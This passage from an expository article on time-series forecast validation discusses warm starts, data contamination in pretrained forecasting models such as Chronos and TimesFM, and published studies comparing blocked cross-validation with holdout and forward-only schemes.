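where θ_new is the solution without the test block and c is a factor between 0 and 1. With c = 0.9, 12 per cent of the initial difference remains after 20 steps and 0.003 per cent after 100. If the data say little about a parameter, c can be 0.999, and then 90 per cent remains after 100 steps. Ridge regression run to full convergence has only one solution, so the starting point doesn't matter. Neural networks have many, and analysts often stop their training early, so part of what the starting parameters learned from the test block may remain.

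One safe arrangement for ten blocks starts with two fits, one on each half of the series. The parameters fitted on blocks 6 to 10 are the starting point for the five models tested on blocks 1 to 5, and those fitted on blocks 1 to 5 are the starting point for the other five. No model then starts from parameters fitted to its own test block. (If the splits use a gap, these two fits should also leave out the rows next to the middle of the series.) If a warm start cuts the remaining training to 30 per cent, the total is 1 + 10 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 3.7 minutes instead of nine. The estimate is for a network trained in two stages, which may not perform exactly like one trained from random values.

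### Models that arrive already trained

Time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai, are neural networks that their developers train once on a large collection of series from many fields. Users then give the model the recent values of a new series and get a forecast without any fitting. The analyst has no training set to separate from the test set, so they can test the model on the whole series and use the ten blocks only to group the errors.

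The forecasts still take time. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, measured a median of 0.018 seconds per series for Chronos-2, compared with 3.8 seconds for an automatic ARIMA search. At Chronos-2's speed, forecasting each of the 100,000 hours separately would take half an hour, longer than the nine minutes for blocked cross-validation with the one-minute model. Forecasting only once a day, at midnight, would take a little over a minute.

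The larger problem is that the model may have seen the test data in pretraining. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models. Only 6 per cent of the 401 datasets they identified had never been used to train any of the models. One popular dataset, Australian electricity demand, was pretraining data for some models and test data for others. Part of it also circulates under another name with all values divided by 1,000, so checking dataset names is not enough to rule out overlap.

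Information can also leak through other series from the same period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast metro ridership in Madrid with a model trained only on bus, road and train traffic. The mean absolute error was 43 per cent lower when the training data included the test period than when the data ended before it. In their own experiment, Meyer and colleagues trained a small network on 484 series and forecast the S&P 500 share index through the crash of early 2020. The average error up to 1 May fell from about 217 points to 190 when seven other stock indices in the training data ran through 2020 instead of stopping in December 2019. A gap around the test block can't prevent this leak, because the information comes from other series.

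### How much pretraining on the test data helps

A model does not always forecast a series much better because it saw that series in training. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared about 300 stretches of daily rainfall from the Chronos training files with 300 from other American gauges in the same years. Chronos did slightly worse on the stretches in its training files. So did five other models whose published training data don't include the gauges in those files, which suggests that these gauges are harder to forecast.

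After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimate that having seen the data could have lowered the loss by at most 5.2 per cent, or 5.7 per cent if they allow for nearby gauges recording the same storms. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the values that occurred. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5 per cent or more, so a smaller one remains possible.

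They also added copies of rainfall records to new training data and counted how many times a model had to train on a record before it forecast that record noticeably better. It took 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but Moirai showed no effect even after 320. They estimate that Chronos's pretraining included each day of the real gauge records only about once. TimesFM also improved on records when it had trained only on near-copies or blends of them, so leaving the exact test series out of its training data may not prevent this.

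Other evidence suggests larger effects. Yang and colleagues cite work in which researchers retrained Moirai without data related to a benchmark, and its scores got worse on most of the affected datasets. The retraining also removed what the model had learned about similar series, while the rainfall study isolates the effect of having seen one particular gauge. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither gives a correction that an analyst could apply to electricity demand.

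Even a small advantage from leakage matters when the other candidates are fitted by blocked cross-validation, because they don't share it. The two models from the first section have true losses of 1.06 and 1.08. If the worse one is pretrained and leakage lowers its estimated loss by 2 per cent, it appears to be the better model.

### Checking for contamination and testing on new data

A low error is poor evidence of contamination, since a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast anyway. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model briefly on the suspect dataset. If the model has seen the data before, its loss tends to fall faster while its parameters change less. Comparing it with similar models that have not seen the data helps to distinguish prior exposure from an easy dataset. In tests on six models and 187 datasets, this method detected contamination better than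 ten methods adapted from work on language models. The contamination labels came from the developers' documentation, so any undocumented overlap would be labelled clean.

Testing on data recorded after the model's release is more reliable. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested 13 forecasting methods this way on seven groups of series, and pretrained models did best on five of them. On Danish electricity data, the classical Theta method ranked first, though several pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method beat repeating past values.

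The electricity result is based on little data. All the forecasts start on 1 January 2026 and the hourly ones cover 48 steps, so the test consists of 46 series over two days, the first of which was a public holiday. Results from any single holdout depend on the period chosen, and this is an extreme case.

Testing on new data also doesn't remove the benefit of having trained on similar series. Wikipedia page views make up most of the TimesFM training data, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that its advantage over Chronos was larger on new page views than on anything else. This benefit will last for an analyst who forecasts page views. It is misleading only if the analyst expects the same accuracy on other kinds of series.

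Live benchmarks collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) scores each model only on tasks issued after the model joined. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) studies carbon intensity in Nordic power grids. It tests the models on data from after their release and also logs forecasts each day before most of the outcomes are known.

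For the town's electricity demand, the safest test period starts on the model's release date. Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, so a record that ends in early December 2026 has about 10,000 hours of later data, or one block. Timestral came out on 15 October 2026, so the same record has only seven weeks of later data. If the town has never published its readings, the analyst can also test on the other ten years, since the model can't have trained on the series itself, though it may still have trained on weather or national demand from those years.

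## How close the estimates come to real forecast error

The case for and against blocked cross-validation has rested so far on theory and worked examples. Several groups of researchers have also compared its estimates with forecast errors measured later in the same series. Their experiments share a design:

1. Cut the series into an early part and a late part, usually in the ratio 70:30 or 80:20.
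2. Run every validation scheme on the early part alone and record the estimates.
3. Refit the model on the whole early part.
4. Measure that model's error on the late part and treat it as the true error.
5. Subtract the true error from each estimate.

With a 70:30 split of the hourly series, every scheme would use 70,000 hours to estimate the error, and the true error would come from one model's forecasts of the other 30,000. A scheme's bias is the average difference between its estimate and the true error over many series. The standard deviation of those differences shows how far a single difference typically is from that average.

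The true error is also measured from a sample, so it is noisy on short series. Suppose a series has 200 values, with the first 140 used to estimate the error and the last 60 to measure it, and the model's errors are independent and normal. Even the model's exact expected RMSE would typically differ from the RMSE on the last 60 values by 9 per cent. An estimate from testing on all of the first 140 values would typically differ by 11 per cent, and one from a holdout of the last 42 of those 140 by 14 per cent. The noise in the true error affects all schemes alike, which makes good and bad schemes look more similar than they are.

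### Stationary series

Bergmeir and Benítez published the experiments behind their recommendation in 2012. Bergmeir's thesis, which reprints the study, describes the set-up. They simulated 40 series with dependence on one to five lags, each 1,000 values long, and another 40 with dependence on 10 to 30 lags. They added 29 real series, including laser measurements, traffic through tunnels and delays at airports, and dropped any series that failed a test for stationarity. The models were linear regression, the lasso, a support vector machine and a small neural network. They measured the true error on the last fifth of each series.

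They compared six schemes. Three were five-fold: random folds, contiguous blocks, and random folds with the neighbours of every test row removed from training. The other three each tested on a single fifth of the early data, either the last block, the second block or a random selection. If the last block does poorly because of its position at the end, the second block should do better, whereas if the cause is the small amount of test data, all three should do badly.

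All three single tests gave more scattered estimates than the five-fold schemes. The position of the test data made no visible difference, as expected for stationary series. Random folds did not tend to understate the error. On the simulated series with few lags, the estimates were if anything too high, especially when error was measured relative to a forecast that repeats the last value. Results on the real series were similar but noisier, and on some of them the models did worse than repeating the last value.

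Removing the neighbours of random test rows was impossible for the series with many lags because it would leave almost no training data. With ten lags and five folds, only about seven of the 640 training rows would remain.

Blocks and random folds did about equally well in the experiments, but Bergmeir and Benítez preferred blocks because they avoid most of the theoretical problems and still use all the data.

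*On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation* (Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez, 2014) extended the comparison to directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that correctly predict whether the series will rise or fall. Bergmeir and his colleagues attribute the more precise estimates from blocked cross-validation to its use of all the data. According to Schnaubelt's summary, they prefer blocked cross-validation when samples are small. Small test sets give imprecise estimates of directional accuracy because each forecast is only right or wrong. If 60 per cent of forecasts are right, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points with 40 independent test values and 3.5 with 200.

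In 2018, Bergmeir and colleagues published a theorem on autoregressive models along with a simulation of three stationary processes, generating 1,000 series of 200 values from each. In the first process, each value depends on the previous three. The second is a moving average of the current and previous noise, and the third has a seasonal dependence at a distance of 12 steps. In the working-paper version, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2022) report that K-fold cross-validation compared favourably with both a holdout and the scheme that removes dependent neighbours. Cerqueira and colleagues summarise the result by saying that cross-validation was systematically more accurate, provided that the model was correctly specified.

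### Was the holdout treated fairly?

To address their own objection that the holdout had only one test period, Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the 2018 simulation with 11 schemes, including repeated holdout and several forms of rolling-origin evaluation. In their May 2019 preprint, the single holdout was the worst scheme on the first process. Three rolling-origin schemes that moved forward in blocks were the best, and repeated holdout also beat every form of cross-validation. On the moving-average process, cross-validation was best and the rolling-origin schemes were worst. No scheme was clearly best on the third process. Its seasonal dependence reaches back 12 steps, but the models had only five lags, so they could not use it directly.

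Schnaubelt's simulations, also from 2019, make it possible to check how much of the difference comes from the number of test values alone. One of his baselines is a stationary autoregressive process with 10,000 observations, of which the first 8,000 are for validation and the last 2,000 give the true error. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of values in it. If nothing else mattered, the mean squared difference between estimate and true error would therefore be proportional to

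1/n + 1/2,000,

where n is the number of values that the scheme tests. The table compares this prediction with Schnaubelt's results for linear regression, setting the 10 per cent holdout to 100.

| Scheme | Values tested | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, last 10 per cent | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Holdout, last 30 per cent | 2,400 | 52 | 53 |
| Growing window, last 60 per cent | 4,800 | 40 | 40 |
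| Blocked cross-validation, K = 10 | 8,000 | 36 | 36 |
| Random 10-fold | 8,000 | 36 | 36 |

The match is almost exact. On a stationary series of this length, the accuracy of an estimate depends almost entirely on how many observations the scheme tests. The objection is therefore correct, but it only weakly supports using a holdout, because a forward-only scheme can test more data by moving its origin but can't test the whole series.

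Noise in the true error, the 1/2,000 term, accounts for four fifths of the predicted mean squared miss for blocked cross-validation. The 10 per cent holdout's mean squared miss is just under three times as large. If both were measured against the expected error, which excludes that noise, the holdout's would be ten times as large.

### Real series, and a result that changed

Cerqueira and colleagues then applied the 11 schemes to real data. Their sample almost tripled between the preprint and the 2020 published version, and some conclusions changed with it.

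| | Preprint, 2019 | Published version, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Real series | 62 | 174 |
| Stationary and non-stationary | 31 and 31 | 97 and 77 |
| Best on stationary series | Random folds, then repeated holdout | Blocked folds, with or without a gap |
| Best on non-stationary series | Single and repeated holdout | Repeated holdout, then blocked folds |
| Random folds on non-stationary series | Among the worst | Worst |
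| Schemes that tend to understate the error | Cross-validation in general | Random folds, and rolling origins that refit after every observation |

The reversal for random folds on stationary series is the most important change, though chance may account for some of it. The studies ranked the schemes from 1 to 11 on each series and averaged the ranks. If two schemes are equally good, the difference between their average ranks has a standard error of about 0.8 over 31 series and 0.5 over 97. A narrow lead in the preprint is therefore weak evidence, and the larger sample deserves more weight.

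The published version used three learners: a rule-based regression, a random forest and a penalised linear regression. The conclusions were similar for all three. It also compared each scheme with the repeated holdout and counted two schemes as equal if the sizes of their misses differed by less than 2.5 per cent. On stationary series, only blocked cross-validation and its version with a gap were more likely to beat the repeated holdout than to lose to it. On non-stationary series, the repeated holdout was the better estimator in every comparison.

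Most schemes overstated the error, which fits the theory that smaller training sets make estimates pessimistic. Random folds understated it, probably because leakage lowered the estimates more than the smaller training sets raised them. The rolling-origin schemes that refit after every observation also gave estimates that were too low, although they have no leakage. A plausible explanation is that they test a model that is always up to date, while the true error comes from a model fitted once and left unchanged for the last 30 per cent of the series.

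A test classified each series as stationary or non-stationary by checking for changes in its variation at different time scales. Such a test detects small changes more easily in long series, so the stationary group may include short series whose changes the test missed. "No change detected" and "change detected" are more accurate names for the two groups.

Other characteristics of a series mattered besides stationarity. Both versions of the paper include a decision tree that predicts the best scheme from these characteristics. The tree splits first on acceleration (a ratio of two moving averages) in the preprint, but on kurtosis (which reflects how heavy the distribution's tails are) in the published version. Because the first splits differ, neither tree is a dependable guide for choosing a scheme.

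The length of the series had little effect on how the schemes ranked. In the preprint, there was no sign of an effect in simulated series of 100 to 3,000 values. The published version used 90 real series, each cut to 1,000 observations. The early part of each series grew in steps of 100, and each test used the next 100 observations. The ranking stayed about the same, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would hold for series of 100,000 observations.

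### Changing one property at a time

Real series change in several ways at once, so they don't show which kind of change makes blocked cross-validation less accurate. Schnaubelt simulated 1,000 series for each of 11 processes, two of them stationary. In each of the other nine, only one property changed over time, either the level, the coefficients that link each value to earlier ones, or the variance of the noise. He aimed for coefficient changes of around 10 per cent and compared eight validation schemes.

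His measure is 1 − R², the share of the variance that the model leaves unexplained. If the model leaves 60 per cent unexplained on the late part and a scheme estimates 57 per cent, the estimate is three points too optimistic. The table shows the typical miss for linear regression in percentage points, with the bias in brackets. A negative bias means the estimates are too optimistic on average. The miss is the root mean square of the differences between the estimated and actual shares, so its square is the squared bias plus the squared spread.

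| What changes | Random folds | Blocked folds | Growing window | Holdout, last 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 (0.0) | 1.8 (+0.2) | 1.9 (+0.4) | 3.0 (+0.2) |
| Level wanders | 15.2 (−9.6) | 9.9 (−2.5) | 9.7 (−0.8) | 9.9 (−0.3) |
| Level jumps | 16.1 (−10.2) | 10.6 (−2.8) | 10.5 (−1.1) | 10.4 (−0.7) |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10 per cent | 4.4 (−3.2) | 4.1 (−3.0) | 3.1 (−1.8) | 3.4 (−0.8) |
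| Coefficients follow a cycle | 5.3 (−0.7) | 5.1 (+0.1) | 5.5 (+0.4) | 7.0 (+0.2) |
| Coefficients jump | 13.4 (−1.9) | 12.7 (+0.1) | 11.2 (+0.4) | 8.5 (+0.2) |
| Coefficients wander | 16.1 (−3.3) | 15.0 (−0.3) | 12.6 (+0.1) | 9.7 (+0.3) |
| Noise variance falls | 2.1 (−0.2) | 1.9 (−0.1) | 2.1 (+0.1) | 3.3 (+0.1) |

Blocked cross-validation did well in more of these cases than its reputation on non-stationary data suggests. It was the most accurate of the four schemes when the coefficients followed a cycle or the noise variance fell. When the level of the series wandered or jumped, it was about as accurate as the forward-only schemes, but its estimates were more optimistic.

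When the level changed, the estimates from random folds were biased by about ten points. The likelier cause is the error measure, which divides the squared error by the variance of the test values. A random fold contains values from the whole period, so changes in level add to that variance and make the model look better. The late part of the series covers a single stretch of time, so it has less of this extra variance. Leakage can hardly be the reason, because a linear model with five inputs and thousands of training rows cannot memorise neighbouring rows.

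The good result for falling noise variance also depends on measuring error as the share of variance left unexplained. That share hardly changes as the noise variance shrinks to a hundredth of its starting value, so an estimate from old data remains valid. If an analyst reported unscaled mean squared error instead, blocked cross-validation would overstate it by a factor of about 16, because the noise variance averages 16 times as much over the first 80 per cent of the series as over the last 20.

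When the coefficients shrank steadily, every scheme underestimated the real forecast error because the old test periods were easier to forecast, as in the earlier example of a falling coefficient. Blocked cross-validation had a bias of 3.0 points and a spread of 2.8, while the growing window had a bias of 1.8 and a spread of 2.5. The most accurate scheme was the version of the growing window in which each model forecasts everything up to the end of the early part, which had a miss of 2.9.

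When the coefficients jumped or wandered, blocked cross-validation had almost no bias on average, but the spread was 13 to 15 points. Forecasting became easier in some series and harder in others, so the errors cancelled in the average over 1,000 series. That doesn't help an analyst who has only one series. The holdout on the last tenth did best in these cases despite its small test set, because its test data were the most similar to the late part.

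These random changes were also stronger than the steady one. Schnaubelt applied them to the roots of the process, which determine its coefficients. With a single lag, the coefficient is 1 divided by the root. Moving the root from 1.1 to 1.4, a typical total change in his simulations, lowers the coefficient from 0.91 to 0.71 and the explainable share of the variance from 83 to 51 per cent.

Leaving out five observations on each side of the blocks made almost no difference for any process. The rankings with a random forest and a small neural network were similar to those with linear regression. The main exception was the rolling window, which did worse with the random forest, probably because that model gains most from more training data.

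### How much change is too much

Schnaubelt then kept the length at 10,000 and varied the steady decline of the coefficients between 0 and 30 per cent. Cross-validation and the growing windows were similarly accurate up to a decline of about 6 per cent. The growing windows were better between 6 and 18 per cent, and the holdout on the last tenth was best above 18 per cent. When the model only had to predict whether the series would rise or fall, cross-validation remained competitive until the decline reached about 15 per cent.

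He also fixed the decline at 10 per cent and varied the length of the series from 250 to 50,000 observations. Below about 2,000, blocked cross-validation was among the most accurate schemes. On longer series the growing windows were more accurate, and on the longest the holdout on the last tenth was best. As with the drifting level, a longer series reduces the noise but not the bias.

Whether this applies to a long series depends on why it is long. Eleven years of hourly data contain 24 times as many observations as daily data for the same period, but the town and its habits change by the same amount in both. Forward-only schemes then improve relative to blocked cross-validation as the sampling gets finer. If a series is long because it covers more years, the total change may also be larger, which favours recent test periods even more.

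### Stock returns, tweets and sensor networks

Schnaubelt also ran a test on real data, using daily returns of S&P 500 companies between 1990 and 2015. Each of 1,000 runs drew a period of about five years and 250 companies at random. The models predicted whether a share would beat the group's median return that day. He set aside the first 240 days of each run to compute past returns, which left 1,000 days, or 250,000 rows.

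Every scheme overestimated accuracy. With a random forest, the bias was 0.9 percentage points for random folds, 0.4 for blocked folds and 0.2 for the growing window tested to the end. These biases matter because a typical model for the task is right about 54 per cent of the time, only four points better than guessing. Blocked cross-validation would overstate that advantage by about a tenth, and random folds by more than a fifth. The typical error, which includes the spread of the estimates as well as their bias, was 1.0 point for random folds, 0.7 for blocked folds and 0.5 for the growing window tested to the end.

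In 2018, Mozetič and co-authors compared schemes on several large collections of tweets and, as Cerqueira and colleagues report, found no significant difference between the best form of cross-validation and the best forward-only scheme. Random folds were significantly worse than blocked ones, and Mozetič and co-authors advised against using random folds for classifiers on time-ordered data. All forms of cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the forward-only schemes overestimated it.

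Sensor networks record values that depend on one another in space as well as in time. Oliveira's *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data* (2018) compared variants of cross-validation and forward-only testing on simulated and real data of this kind. Both gave useful estimates. Cross-validation tended to understate the error, and blocking appeared to reduce that bias. The forward-only estimates were very sensitive to the size of the test set.

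These studies agree that random folds are weak, but they are not fully independent, because Luis Torgo co-wrote the tweet study, the sensor study and both versions of the work on 174 real series. Schnaubelt's separate experiments support the same conclusion.

### Whether the estimates pick the best model

An estimate can be wrong about the size of the error and still rank the candidates correctly. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested this on 3,111 real series. Most were daily series from the M4 forecasting competition with at least 500 observations, and the rest were the 174 from the earlier study. They used each of ten schemes to choose among 50 models, variants of 11 algorithms, on the first 70 per cent of each series. They then used the last 30 per cent to find which model was best and how much accuracy each scheme's choice had lost.

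| Scheme | Best model chosen | Loss of accuracy, all series | Series under 1,000 observations | Longer series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked folds | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Blocked folds with a gap | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% | 0.26% |
| Growing window in blocks | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Random folds | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

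The loss is the median percentage by which the chosen model's RMSE exceeded that of the best model. All the schemes found the best model more often than random choice, which would find it 2 per cent of the time, but none found it in more than one series out of ten. Many of the 50 candidates were the same algorithm with slightly different settings, so a scheme could miss the best model and still choose one that was almost as accurate.

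Blocked cross-validation was also among the best schemes for choosing a model, but its lead over random folds was only 0.03 percentage points. Random folds had given the worst error estimates on the 174 series in the earlier study, but their optimism apparently mattered little here because it affected most candidates similarly. The repeated holdout gave the best estimates on non-stationary series but ranked ninth of the ten schemes for choosing a model.

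Only the single holdout was clearly worse than the other schemes. Across all the series, it lost about twice as much accuracy as blocked cross-validation, and its losses varied more between series. On series with more than 1,000 observations, its median loss was only half a per cent, which some analysts will accept because it needs a tenth of the fits. Cerqueira and colleagues likewise conclude that the choice of scheme is not critical unless small differences in accuracy matter, though every scheme occasionally led to a large loss.

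They also tried averaging each model's rank across folds instead of its error, so that one bad fold could not decide the result. Averaging ranks worked about as well as averaging errors. The study did not separate stationary from non-stationary series, so it can't show whether drift leads to the wrong choice of model as often as it makes the error estimate inaccurate. For networks trained on many series, a 2026 comparison by Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, described in the first section, found a similar difference between estimating error and choosing a model.

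### Findings by type of data

The table lists the results for blocked cross-validation with the type of data each came from. Schemes count as close if their typical errors in estimating forecast error differ by only a few per cent.

| Data | Length of series | Blocked cross-validation | Most accurate scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, stationary | 200 to 10,000 | Better than a single holdout | Usually blocked or random folds; rolling origins on one process |
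| Real, no change detected | 500 to 4,000 | Best of 11 schemes | Blocked folds |
| Real, change detected | 500 to 4,000 | Second to the repeated holdout | Repeated holdout |
| Level wanders or jumps | 10,000 | Close to the best, somewhat optimistic | Several forward-only schemes, nearly tied |
| Coefficients follow a cycle | 10,000 | Best | Blocked folds |
| Noise variance changes | 10,000 | At or near the top for the unexplained share of variance | Blocked or random folds |
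| Coefficients shrink steadily | 250 to 50,000 | Good below about 2,000, then too optimistic | Growing window, then a recent holdout |
| Coefficients wander or jump | 10,000 | Unbiased on average, but often far off | Holdout on the last tenth |
| Stock returns | 1,000 days, 250 companies | Too optimistic | Growing window tested to the end |
| Choosing among 50 models | At least 500 | Among the best | Blocked folds and growing window, nearly tied |

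Very little of this evidence comes from series as long as the hourly one. Cerqueira and colleagues cut their real series at 4,000 observations, and Schnaubelt used 10,000 for most of his processes. He tested lengths up to 50,000 for only one kind of change, and he left blocked cross-validation out of the rise-or-fall forecasts that he extended to 100,000. The stock data have many rows but only 1,000 distinct days.

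In Schnaubelt's results for 10,000 observations, blocked cross-validation had a spread of 1.8 points on the stationary process, and a 10 per cent decline in the coefficients added a bias of about 3 points. The bias grew almost in proportion to the decline, so it would equal the spread at a decline of about 6 per cent, which is where the growing windows began to outperform blocked cross-validation. As a rough extrapolation, ten times as many observations would shrink the spread to about 0.6 points, and a decline of only 2 per cent over the whole record would then be enough to give forward-only schemes the advantage.

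An error of 0.6 points in the unexplained share of the variance is small for most purposes, though. On a series of 100,000 observations with so little change, the estimate from blocked cross-validation could be less accurate than the others compared and still be accurate enough to use.
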